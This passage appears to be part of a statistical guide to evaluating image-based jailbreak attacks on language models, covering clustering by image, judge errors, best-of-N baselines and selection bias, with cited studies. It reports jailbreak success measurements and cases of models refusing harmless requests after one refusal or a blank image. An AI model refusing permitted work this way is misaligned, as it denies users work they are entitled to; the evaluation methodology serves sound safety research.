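Pairing may be part of the reason. If an image makes the model more cautious in both conditions, its effect cancels in the difference. A correlation estimated from raw scores can therefore be too high for a paired comparison, so evaluators should estimate $r$ from the differences.

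### Counting images instead of pairs

Suppose the 11 discordant pairs in the example are spread over the ten images as follows.

| Images | Newly harmful answers per image | Newly safe answers per image | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated correlation for this arrangement is 0.32. There are three common ways to analyse it.

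The simplest is to average the four differences for each image and treat the ten averages as the data. Their mean is still 17.5 points. Their standard deviation is 35.5 points, and dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 11.2. With only ten values, the evaluator should also replace 1.96 by 2.26, a multiplier from the *t distribution*, which allows for the error in a standard deviation estimated from so little data. The interval then runs from −7.9 to 42.9 points. (If some images had more prompts than others, averaging the averages would give every image equal weight, which changes the estimate as well as its error.)

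A second option is a sign-flip test on whole images. The evaluator adds up the differences for each image, then flips the sign of each total rather than of each pair. The non-zero totals are one 4, five 1s and two −1s. These eight totals have 256 possible sign patterns, and 58 of them give a net change of at least 7 in either direction, so the p-value is 58/256, or 0.23.

The third option is to bootstrap images. Each resample draws ten images with replacement and keeps all four pairs of every image drawn. The rest works like the ordinary bootstrap. Chandrahas's software library has a function for this.

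| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact sign test on pairs | p = 0.065 |
| Percentile bootstrap of pairs | 2.5 to 32.5 points |
| t interval on image averages | −7.9 to 42.9 points |
| Sign flips of whole images | p = 0.23 |
| Percentile bootstrap of images | −2.5 to 40.0 points |

Miller's correction for related questions gives a similar standard error of 10.6 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the correction, which multiplies the deviations of every two items in the same cluster and adds these products to the usual variance.

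The evidence looks weaker because more than half of the net rise comes from one image. Without that image, the rise would be 3 in 36, or 8.3 percentage points.

The same 11 discordant pairs would give stronger evidence if they were distributed differently across images. Suppose the nine newly harmful answers came from nine different images, and the two newly safe ones came from two of those nine. Seven images would then have a net increase and none a net decrease, and the sign-flip p-value would be 2/128, or 0.016, lower than the p-value for the pairs. The four counts of the two-by-two table are therefore not enough when pairs share images, and a paper should also report the results for each image. Evaluators also need to choose the unit of analysis in advance, because either unit can give the more favorable result.

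### Five images cannot reach 0.05

The p-value formula in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) always counts the observed sign pattern. In a two-sided test, it also counts the pattern with every sign reversed. There are $2^G$ patterns for $G$ images, so the p-value can never be lower than $2/2^G$.

With five images, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A test on whole images therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if the attack makes every image much more harmful and each image has 200 prompts. The minimum is 0.031 for six images and 0.002 for ten. Images without a net change don't count towards $G$, so the evaluators should plan for more than six.

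The image bootstrap doesn't have this safeguard. If the average difference is positive for every image, it is also positive in every resample, so the interval excludes zero. This happens even with two images, where the sign-flip p-value is at least 0.5. The ordinary bootstrap has the same fault, which is why four changed pairs are enough for its interval to exclude zero.

Cluster methods have to estimate how much images differ from one another, and ten images provide only ten numbers for this. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how often a 95% cluster bootstrap interval contained the right score. Coverage was 97% for 100 maths problems made from 50 templates, 93% with 20 templates and 85% with ten. For 40 programming tasks from two software repositories it was 53%, and for tasks from a single repository it was zero, because every resample then consists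 of the same repository.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb from econometrics that standard errors corrected for clustering need about 50 clusters, but few attack studies use 50 images. According to the paper, a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 clusters has a false-alarm rate of 8% to 12%.

Sign flips are the safest of the three methods when there are few images. If the attack has no effect, the test's false-alarm rate stays within the chosen level, however few the images. To test the weaker hypothesis that the average effect is zero, the differences must be symmetric around zero, as with single pairs. For regressions with a small, fixed number of clusters, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) adds the condition that the clusters be similar to one another.

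With ten images, it seems best to report the sign-flip p-value, the t interval and all ten averages. Readers can then see whether one image produced the result.

### When every prompt goes with every image

So far each image has had its own prompts, but evaluators often use the same prompts for all images. This is called a *crossed* design. If the 40 pairs combine ten images with the same four prompts, each pair shares its image with three others and its prompt with nine others.

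Clustering by image alone then misses part of the error. Suppose images account for 30% of the variance of the differences, prompts for 20% and everything else for 50%. In units of the variance of one difference, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{0.3}{10}+\frac{0.2}{4}+\frac{0.5}{40}=0.0925.$$

The 40 pairs carry about as much information as 11 independent ones (1/0.0925). The prompts contribute more error than the images because there are only four prompts, even though the prompt matters less than the image for any single pair. Flipping the signs of whole prompts wouldn't help either, since the p-value couldn't fall below 2/16, or 0.125.

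The usual remedy is to resample both the images and the prompts. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) draws rows and columns separately with replacement, which here means drawing ten images and four prompts. If a resample contains one image twice and one prompt three times, their pair enters it six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) applies the same count to participants who respond to a list of words.

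This method is approximate. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), Peter McCullagh proved that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data, and that resampling both sides slightly overstates the variance. This error is tolerable, but four prompts are too few to represent all similar prompts under any method.

Correcting for repetition on both sides of the pairs doesn't always change the conclusions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had models answer 116 survey questions under as many as 2,700 biographical profiles. Its main findings held when the researchers allowed for repeated questions and repeated profiles, though the study had many of both.

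### Four claims from one table

The right unit depends on what the evaluators want to claim. The standard errors below apply when each image has its own prompts.

| Claim | What a repeat study would change | Independent units | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack changed the answers to these 40 items | Only the model's random choices | Repeated answers | Unknown from one answer per condition |
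| It would do so for similar prompts with these ten images | The prompts | 40 prompts | 6.6 |
| It would do so for similar images | The images and their prompts | 10 images | 11.2 |
| The attack method works when someone runs it again | The runs that produce the altered images | 1 to 10 runs | 11.2 at best |

The 6.6 points come only from variation between prompts within each image, because repeating the study with the same images would leave the differences between images unchanged. A claim about these images alone has the narrowest interval, roughly 4.5 to 30.5 points. It can still be useful, for example to a company that shows the same ten images to all its users and may not care about others.

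The last row depends on how the researchers made the altered images. Ten separate runs of the method give ten units. If they ran it once and applied the same alteration to all ten images, there is only one unit.

Some attacks aim for a single altered image that works with many prompts. If evaluators test one such image with 40 prompts and find 20 newly harmful answers and none newly safe, the exact sign test gives a p-value of about $2\times10^{-6}$. This is good evidence that the image makes harmful answers more common for prompts like these. It isn't evidence of how often the method produces an image that strong, because the study has no data on how much runs differ. For a claim about the method, $G$ in the formula is 1, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2, or 1.

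To support a claim about the method, the evaluators would have to run it several times, preferably from different starting images, and test every resulting image, including the failures. Testing four prompts on each of ten such images would give better evidence about the method than testing 40 prompts on one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to human attackers. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous answer, they count as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur warns that counting probes as trials is the most likely way to misuse the calculations in the evaluator's favour.

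Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no harmful answers. If 40 attacked runs carry only as much information as 21 independent ones, the rule-of-three upper limit on the true harm rate rises from 7.5% to about 14%. Kaur calls this use of an effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends a model in which the harm rate varies between clusters. For either approach, evaluators have to estimate the correlation within clusters from other data, because it can't be estimated from a test with no harmful answers.

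Kaur asks evaluators to report the unit they count as a trial, the correlation and the effective sample size. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures from AI developers, none reported how its test items depended on each other.

### Forty faces

In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o to detect morphing attacks, which blend two faces into one passport photo so that both people can pass as its owner. They compared a hand-written prompt with one selected from 50 candidates using separate validation data. The test set had 40 people, each with three morphed photos made by different techniques, so they could treat either the person or the photo as the unit of analysis.

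The hand-written prompt missed 84 of the 120 morphs and the selected prompt missed 23. The selected prompt caught every morph that the hand-written prompt caught, so all 61 discordant pairs favored the selected prompt, and the exact McNemar test gave a p-value of $9\times10^{-19}$. Ramachandra and Li treat this only as supplementary evidence, because the three photos of each person aren't independent. Their main analysis uses the person as the unit, and in it the selected prompt missed fewer morphs for 37 people and tied for three.

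A sign test on those 37 people gives $2/2^{37}$, or about $10^{-11}$. This p-value is more than ten million times as high as before, but the conclusion is the same. Their weaker comparison was between the selected prompt and one that the system had revised once after validation. The split was 15–0 by photo and 13–0 by person, so counting people instead of photos raises the p-value from 0.00006 to 0.0002.

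Resampling people gave a narrower interval for the difference, 43.3 to 58.3 points, than a normal approximation that treated the 120 photos as independent, which gave 41.9 to 59.8. The selected prompt helped by 27.5 points with one morphing technique and by 80 with another. Each person contributed one photo per technique, so resampling people keeps the mix of techniques constant. The interval for independent photos is wider because it lets that mix vary, adding error that the study design had removed.

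The result supports a claim about similar people, but it is weaker evidence about prompt selection in general because the comparison involves one hand-written prompt, one selected prompt and one model.

### Forty chat sessions

DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, studied whether one refusal in a chat leads to others. In 30 sessions on ChatGPT's website, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photo and asked the model to remove the watermark. After the model refused, DeVilling requested four unrelated, harmless images, such as a coffee cup on a table. The model refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten control sessions without the photo, it refused none of the 40 requests.

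DeVilling compared the two rates with Fisher's exact test, which is meant for two separate groups rather than pairs, and reports a p-value below 0.0001. Recomputing it from the counts gives about $10^{-33}$. But the test treats 160 requests as independent, although the four in each session share a conversation history. Shared history often affects standard errors. When *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treated the three answers in each conversation as a cluster, most of the standard errors for its main effect grew.

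The paper gives enough detail to redo the comparison by session. The model refused all four requests in 26 of the 30 sessions, and the four successes fell in four different sessions. Each of the 30 sessions therefore contained at least three refusals, while the ten controls contained none. If the opening made no difference, the chance that the ten sessions without refusals would be the ten controls is 1 in 847,660,528, or about $10^{-9}$. Counting only sessions in which the model refused everything gives 26 of 30 against 0 of 10, with a p-value of about $10^{-6}$, which also supports the claim.

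The successes were spread so evenly across the 30 sessions that requests within a session show no sign of positive correlation. The session is still the right unit because DeVilling applied the treatment to whole sessions. *GYROval* cites an argument by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that researchers should define clusters by how they sample and assign treatments, not by correlation alone.

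The control rate is less certain than it appears from DeVilling's interval, which is 0% to 8.8% for 0 refusals out of 40 requests. For 0 out of 10 sessions, the exact interval for the share of sessions with a refusal is 0% to 31%. For the 30 treated sessions, it is 88% to 100%, so the two session intervals are still far apart.

Even if we count sessions, the study covers only one photo and one opening request, because all 30 sessions used the same ones. The control sessions had no upload, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of a refused request from the effect of having any photo in the conversation.

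### Planning by the number of sources

Qiu asked whether evaluators can predict, before running a study, how much clustering will reduce the precision of their results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each maths problem into a template with many variants. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from ten templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. With 100 templates and one problem from each, it was 2.7 points. A ten-point difference between two models could therefore be noise when the problems come from only ten templates.

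Qiu estimated the correlation at 0.74 from a pilot with 15 other source questions. By the textbook design effect, this should make the standard deviation 2.77 times as large, but the measured factor on questions outside the pilot was 3.52. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the design with 100 templates used a large share of those available, which made its score unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

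On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation was only about 0.04. Results from ten earlier systems could predict the effect of clustering for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

The pilot estimate also helps after the study. On the ten-template design, the cluster bootstrap had 85% coverage, while widening the ordinary interval by the pilot's design effect gave 93%. This works because the pilot provides information about differences between templates that ten templates alone cannot.

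For a pilot, Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With only six source questions, predictions for individual pilots ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. The pilot and main study must not share sources. In an early version of the analysis, easy and hard variants of the same question were split between the two. For images, all crops or edits of one photo must be in the same study.

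Qiu's correlations describe the scores of one model under one condition. An attack study needs the correlation of the differences between attack and baseline scores, so its pilot has to include both conditions. If all the prompts for each image come from a single harm category, the estimate will mix the effect of the image with that of the category. Qiu found this problem on another maths benchmark, where the formula fitted well although the groups were combinations of subject and difficulty.

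In the running example, with a correlation of 0.3, doubling the prompts per image from four to eight would lower the standard error from 10.8 to 9.7 points. Doubling the images to 20 would lower it to 7.6, for the same 80 pairs. New images may cost more, however, because each needs its own attack. If attacking an image costs as much as running $k$ pairs, survey statisticians' standard formula puts the most economical number of prompts per image at

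$$m=\sqrt{k\,\frac{1-r}{r}}.$$

For $k=20$ and $r=0.3$ this is about seven. If attacking an image costs no more than running a pair, it is one or two.

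## Could randomness, the judge or the choice of pairs produce the difference?

Suppose the evaluators use 40 different images and prompts, so that the pairs are independent, and again find that nine answers turned harmful and two turned safe. The attack may have caused the difference, but it's also possible that the model answered differently by chance, the evaluators picked pairs that favour the attack, or the judge labelled the attacked answers more harshly.

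### A model that disagrees with itself

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt and image can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Setting a parameter called *temperature* to zero can reduce the randomness, but some models' answers still vary. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether attaching a blank image makes models refuse more often, in a separate study from the guardrail tests described earlier. At temperature zero, one model refused 51%, 54% and 53% of its text-only prompts in three collections.

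If the attack does nothing, this randomness is as likely to produce a harmful answer in the clean run as in the attacked one, so it doesn't bias a sign test. But it adds discordant pairs in both directions, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

Repeated answers reduce the problem. Let $p_i$ be the probability of a harmful answer to item $i$ under attack, and $q_i$ the probability when clean. With $N$ items and $K$ answers per item in each condition, the variance of the mean difference is

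$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i-q_i)+\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}+\overline{q_i(1-q_i)}}{K}\right].$$

This is the variance from Miller's sample-size formula, written for yes-or-no outcomes. The first term is the variation between items. The second is the random variation between answers to the same item, and only this term shrinks as $K$ grows.

One extra run of each condition gives a rough estimate of both terms. Two clean runs of an item disagree with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, so half the share of labels that flip between them estimates the clean part of the random variation, and the attack part can be estimated the same way. If 4 of 40 labels in the running example flip between two clean runs and 6 of 40 between two attacked runs, the random part is 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125, about half of the total variance of 0.244.

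| Answers per item and condition | Model runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 160 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 400 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 800 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | – | 5.5 |

The same 400 runs would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points if they covered 200 different pairs. Evaluators who collect repeated answers should average them for each item before testing, because treating five answers to each of 40 items as 200 pairs would repeat the clustering mistake. The averages are fractions, so a sign-flip test or a t interval suits them better than a plain sign test.

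Averaging helped more in the tests of correctness that Wang analysed. On HumanEval, with one answer per question, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a significant paired result. With many answers per question, 2 to 4 points were enough. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large. It is unclear how far these ratios carry over to attacks, since an attack may work every time on some items and never on others.

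Lowering the temperature does not replace repeats. On a coding benchmark, Wang found more random variation than variation between items at a temperature of 0.8 and the reverse at 0.2, but the total was about the same. When a lower temperature stops a model's answers to an item from varying, it in effect fixes one of the possible answers, and the result for a different item might have been fixed the other way.

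Some evaluators run the whole test several times and report the spread of the overall rates. That spread contains none of the variation between items, so it can't support a claim about similar prompts. It also gives an imprecise estimate of the random part. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one calculated question by question. A related mistake is to treat the variance of the item averages as the variation between items. With $K$ answers per item, that variance still includes $1/K$ of the random part. With five answers per question on MATH500, ignoring this led to errors of about 70%, and adding more questions didn't reduce them.

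### Comparing clean with clean

The evaluators can also compare the two clean runs using the same judge and test, treating one as if it were the attack condition. Both runs are meant to have the same setup, so a clear difference would point to a fault in the procedure. For example, the provider may have updated the model between the runs, or a script may have used different settings.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks its own method for measuring whether further training has changed a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting shutdown. It first compares two independent samples of the same unchanged model, and the difference was zero, as it should be. It then tests models trained on known shares of subtly harmful medical advice, which shows that the method can detect a real change. An attack study could copy both steps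 by comparing two independent samples of the clean baseline and by including an attack already known to work.

The instrument also separates the judge's noise from the model's. Most of the noise came from the model, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Both conditions also need the same generation settings, because reasoning can affect the result. With this instrument, a model that reasoned before answering showed no detectable shift even when three quarters of its training data were harmful, but with reasoning switched off, it shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

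But a clean-against-clean run on 40 pairs will miss many faults. In the earlier example, the exact test had only 17% power to detect a 10-point rise, and its power would be no higher if a software update caused the rise instead of an attack. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the two collections were equivalent. Showing equivalence would require a margin fixed in advance and many more pairs.

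Preventing drift is safer than looking for it afterwards. In their attachment study, Zhang and colleagues collected both sides of every comparison in a single job, with overlapping time windows. As a further control, they shuffled 200 requests, one per prompt and condition, and sent them as a single batch. For the three models tested, the effect was 18, 23 and 42 points with shuffling, compared with 22, 23 and 38 points without it. The model with a 23-point effect both times had returned exactly the same responses as before, so only the other two provide evidence about the order of the runs.

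### The same number of tries

Randomness in the model's answers creates a false difference if the attack gets more tries than the clean baseline. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time in both conditions. The evaluators run each item once in the clean condition but five times under attack, and count the attack as successful if any of the five answers is harmful. The expected rates are 10% and 41%, so a useless attack appears to add 31 percentage points.

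Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison with this problem. One attack method scored 89% by taking the best of 392 answers per request, while its rival scored 31% with a single answer. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be harmful. They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

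Counting the worst of several answers is reasonable because a persistent user can ask a question many times, and a safety team may want to know the chance of at least one harmful answer. The clean condition then needs the same number of tries and the same settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend reporting this matched baseline alongside a single-answer one.

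More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge falsely flags 2% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests and used either selected or unfiltered answers to decide whether a request had succeeded, depending on the scoring procedure. A check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, and a language model used as a judge gave 50%. One researcher's informal reading suggested about 42%.

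### Items chosen for their clean answers

If the model's answer to an item is already harmful in the clean condition, that item can't show an attack turning a safe answer harmful. It therefore seems sensible to attack only the items that the model refused in a first clean run. Using that same run as the baseline is a mistake, because every baseline answer is then safe by construction and can change only towards harm.

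Suppose the attack does nothing and each run has a 10% chance of a harmful answer. If the evaluators select 40 items with a safe first answer and run them with the altered image, on average four will turn harmful by chance and none can turn safe. In the tests, changes that all go in one direction count as the strongest evidence of an effect.

| Method | One-way changes needed | Chance with a useless attack |
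|---|---|---|
| Exact sign test | 6 | 21% |
| Mid-p sign test | 5 | 37% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 4 | 58% |

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The first run's results reflected both each item's usual behaviour and luck, and the selection kept the lucky ones. The same mistake makes a defence look more effective than it is if evaluators test it only on items that were harmful in an earlier run and use that run as the baseline.

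The size of the selection effect depends on how the chance of a harmful answer varies across items. The figures in the table assume that every item has the same 10% chance. If a fifth of the items draw a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is still 10%, but the selection removes about half of that fifth. An attack with no effect then produces six or more changes only about 2% of the time, although it still appears to add 5.6 percentage points on average. The problem disappears if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

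Evaluators can fix this by running the clean condition again after selecting the items. In the first example, the new run gives an average of 3.6 changes in each direction, and the sign test works as intended. This takes 40 extra model runs. The evaluators should still state how they selected the items, since the result applies only to requests that the model refused at least once.

Researchers can also select a model by its result. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a blank image on five open models and chose the one with by far the largest rise in refusals, 32 points, for further tests. They acknowledge this selection, and to guard against it they collected data from the model twice more, finding rises of 28 and 29 points. We would expect a small fall after selecting the largest result, but an effect that was mostly luck would have fallen much further.

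The same study had a less obvious problem with its choice of prompts. The first 100 came from the top of a benchmark file sorted by category, so they covered only two of its ten categories. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 prompts from each category, the effect barely changed for two models but rose from 23 to 34.7 points for a third. Both runs were valid paired comparisons, but their results applied to different sets of prompts.

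Some prompts don't belong in an attack study. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that models had complied with 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Ten of the requests were about political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly violate the provider's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. If an altered image makes a model answer an acceptable question, it has changed the model's behaviour without causing harm.

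### When the judge makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy on yes-or-no labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and *specificity* is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. One minus the specificity is the *false-positive rate*. If the true harmful-response rate is $\alpha$, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

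$$\text{sensitivity}\times\alpha+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\alpha).$$

If both values are the same in the two conditions, subtracting the clean rate from the attacked rate gives

$$\text{reported rise}=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\text{true rise}.$$

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would shrink a true rise of 17.5 percentage points to 14.9. It would also add noise by mislabelling some tied pairs. If the invented 9–2 split were correct and the judge's errors were independent, the average reported split would be about 9.3 to 3.4.

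Equal judge errors in both conditions can therefore mask an attack's effect, but they don't create one. The disposition-drift instrument relies on this when it compares a model before and after training, on the grounds that a judge's constant biases cancel. A constant added to both rates does cancel, but equal errors also shrink the difference between the rates, so a study that reports the size of an effect should allow for this.

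Judge errors are a bigger problem when their rates differ between conditions. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 20% in both conditions and the judge catches all of them, but it also flags 2% of safe answers in the clean condition and 12% under attack. The measured rates will be 21.6% and 29.6%, an 8-point rise caused entirely by the judge. A larger sample makes this false rise look more significant. With 400 pairs and no real change in any of them, about 38 would appear to turn harmful and 6 to turn safe, and a sign test would give a p-value of about $10^{-6}$.

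A good overall score for the judge doesn't rule this out. Researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge in this example has a kappa of 0.84 over both conditions combined, which many papers would call "almost perfect".

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each of two systems' answers are harmful. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet it labels 46% of the first system's answers harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures fit a judge that catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

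Attacked answers may well be harder to judge than baseline answers. An attack can make a model ramble, repeat parts of the request or produce confident nonsense, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake some of these answers for successful attacks. An attacked answer may also begin with a refusal and then comply, which could lower the judge's sensitivity and hide part of the effect.

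The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how far judges can disagree. They tested eight attack methods on 50 requests and three models, and scored the answers with three procedures. For one family of attacks, a check for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A trained classifier counted 94, and a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted only 4 (2.7%). The attack family ranked first of eight under the first two procedures and last under the third. In 31 of the 50 selected answers from one model, the model only restated the request. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase but provides no help with the request.

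No procedure was the strictest for every attack. For another attack, the classifier labelled none of the 150 cases as successes, while the language-model judge labelled 56. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that these differences are statistically significant. They also hadn't validated the language-model judge against independent labels, so its earlier low count isn't necessarily correct.

Their table also includes results for unaltered requests. On the Vicuna model, the refusal-phrase check counted 15 successes out of 50 without an attack and 50 with the highest-ranked attack family, a rise of 70 percentage points. The language-model judge counted 12 and 3, a fall of 18 points. Whether the attack appeared to raise or lower success therefore depended on the judge, even though the attack had several answers per request to choose from.

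### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label a random subset of the pairs, the evaluators can estimate the judge's bias and remove it. *Prediction-powered inference* does this. Let $\bar h_n$ be the mean human-labelled difference on $n$ pairs, $\bar j_n$ the judge's mean difference on the same pairs, and $\bar j_N$ the judge's mean difference on all $N$ pairs. The corrected estimate is

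$$\hat\delta=\bar h_n+\lambda(\bar j_N-\bar j_n).$$

The human labels give the basic estimate, and the judge's labels only adjust it for the luck of which pairs people labelled. For example, suppose the judge's labels show a rise of 20 points over 400 pairs. On 50 random pairs, the judge's labels show a rise of 24 points and the human labels show 16. According to the judge's labels, the attack worked 4 points better on those 50 pairs than on all 400, so if the adjustment has full weight ($\lambda=1$), the estimate is 16 − 4, or 12 points. If the judge is poor, setting $\lambda$ near zero leaves the human result almost unchanged.

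The labelled pairs must be a random sample. If people label the clearest answers, or the ones that looked suspicious, the correction can add its own bias. Relabelling only the discordant pairs can also add bias, because it can remove false changes but can't find true changes that the judge recorded as ties.

Arawjo tested what happens without a correction and found that high agreement between the judge and humans offers little protection against false alarms. On a five-point scale, the risk of a false alarm was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90 by several measures, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely reason is that a consistent judge repeats the same bias on every item, whereas noise in the scores would mask it. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa lowered the risk but didn't remove it.

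The evalstats package therefore corrects all its estimates and tests when the user supplies human labels. It requires at least 15 labels, partly because earlier work found that the correction performs poorly with very few. Its main comparison function also needs at least 50 items to apply the correction, so it would not correct the results for the 40 invented pairs.

### Should people label all 40 pairs?

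For a study of this size, they probably should. Arawjo gives a formula for how much a judge adds to the human labels. If $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the judge's results and the human ones, $n$ labels out of $N$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

labels without a judge. With 15 labelled pairs out of 40 and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, which Arawjo considers the minimum for a worthwhile judge, they are worth 20. With a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 they are worth 30. Even a perfect judge only brings the total to 40, which the evaluators can reach by labelling the other 25 pairs.

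Forty pairs give 80 answers. At two minutes each, one person can label them all in less than three hours. Two people can therefore each label the full set independently, then discuss the cases where they disagree. They should see the answers in random order, without being told which condition produced them. An answer that describes the altered image may still reveal its condition, but hiding the labels removes the most obvious reason for labelling attacked answers more harshly.

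Human labels have drawbacks too. People also disagree about partial compliance, so they need written criteria before they start. Some answers may be disturbing or dangerous, and Nguyen and colleagues advise protecting labellers from unnecessary exposure. The workload grows quickly, since five answers per item in each condition would already mean 400 answers to read. With that many, using a judge and having people label a random sample becomes attractive.

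### Three judges and a hundred human labels

The attachment study of September 2026 tested its judge more thoroughly than most studies do. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 100 prompts as text alone and with a blank image, then compared the results with an exact McNemar test. The main comparison used harmless questions on sensitive topics, so it measured unnecessary refusals. Attaching the image raised the refusal rate from 12% to 63% for one commercial model, from 12% to 46% for a second and from 11% to 34% for a third. A fourth showed no clear change.

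An image might also change the style of an answer, for example by adding disclaimers that a judge mistakes for a refusal. The researchers therefore had a second model rescore the saved answers behind their main tables. Most estimates moved by a point or two, and only one comparison lost significance. Its effect was 10 points and had already not been significant in a larger test.

Both judges came from the same company and could make the same mistakes, so a third judge from another company rescored the most important results. On the 300-prompt version of the test, the three effects were 52.3, 36.3 and 34.7 points with the original judge and 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 with the third. The third judge labelled more answers as refusals in both conditions, so most of the extra refusals cancelled out in the difference. Rerunning the original judge on the same 100 answers changed two of its labels, so the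 judge adds a little noise even when the model's answers are fixed.

Three language models could still make the same mistake, so the researchers checked the judge against 100 answers that a human had labelled without seeing its verdicts. The judge overcounted refusals by a net two of the 49 text-only answers (4.1 points) and four of the 51 answers to prompts with images (7.8 points). The 3.8-point difference is the part of the error that pairing can't remove, and its 95% interval runs from −8.3 to 15.9 points.

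Zhang and colleagues conclude that the check protects their effects of 34 points or more but does not fully protect those of about 23, and they don't claim that the bias cancels. Their labels also came from a related experiment in which the images had content, so they may not describe the judge's errors with blank images. If the judge's error differed by 15.9 points between conditions, that would explain almost all of the 17.5-point rise in the running example. Narrowing such an interval to about 5 points either way would require nearly 300 human labels per condition, far more than the 80 answers the evaluators could have labelled by hand.

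## What changes when several attacks share one baseline?

Suppose evaluators run five attacks on the 40 invented pairs and compare each with the same clean run. Reusing the clean run saves 160 model runs. But five tests are more likely than one to produce a false alarm, and any chance variation in the clean results affects all five comparisons.

### More tests, more false alarms

If no attack has any effect and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among $m$ independent tests, called the *family-wise error rate*, is $1-0.95^m$. That is 23% for five tests and 40% for ten. With few pairs, the exact sign test has a smaller risk of a false alarm, about 2% in the calculations by Fagerland and colleagues, so the family-wise rate for five such tests would be about 10%.

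The number of tests grows when evaluators split the results by model and harm category. Five attacks, four models and six categories make 120 tests. At a 5% significance level, we would expect six false alarms even if none of the attacks had any effect. Each category would contain only six or seven of the 40 pairs. With seven pairs, the lowest possible exact p-value is 0.016. Correcting it for six categories gives 0.094, so no category could reach significance.

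### A lucky clean run

Suppose each of 40 items has a 20% chance of a harmful answer, with or without an attack. We would expect eight harmful answers in the clean run, but there is an 8% chance of four or fewer. If there are four, every attack will appear to add about 10 percentage points.

The comparisons are correlated because they all use the same clean answers. Let $v$ be the variance of a single outcome and $c$ the covariance between two conditions on the same item. If the attacks do nothing, $v$ is the same for every condition and $c$ is the same for every pair of conditions. The difference between an attack and the clean run then has variance $2(v-c)$. The differences for two attacks have covariance $v-c$, so their correlation is one half.

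For tests based on the normal distribution with many pairs, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one false alarm among five attacks from 23% to 18%, but it makes false alarms more likely to occur together. Five attacks with no effect would all look harmful in about one in 2,400 studies with a shared clean run, compared with about one in 100 million with separate clean runs.

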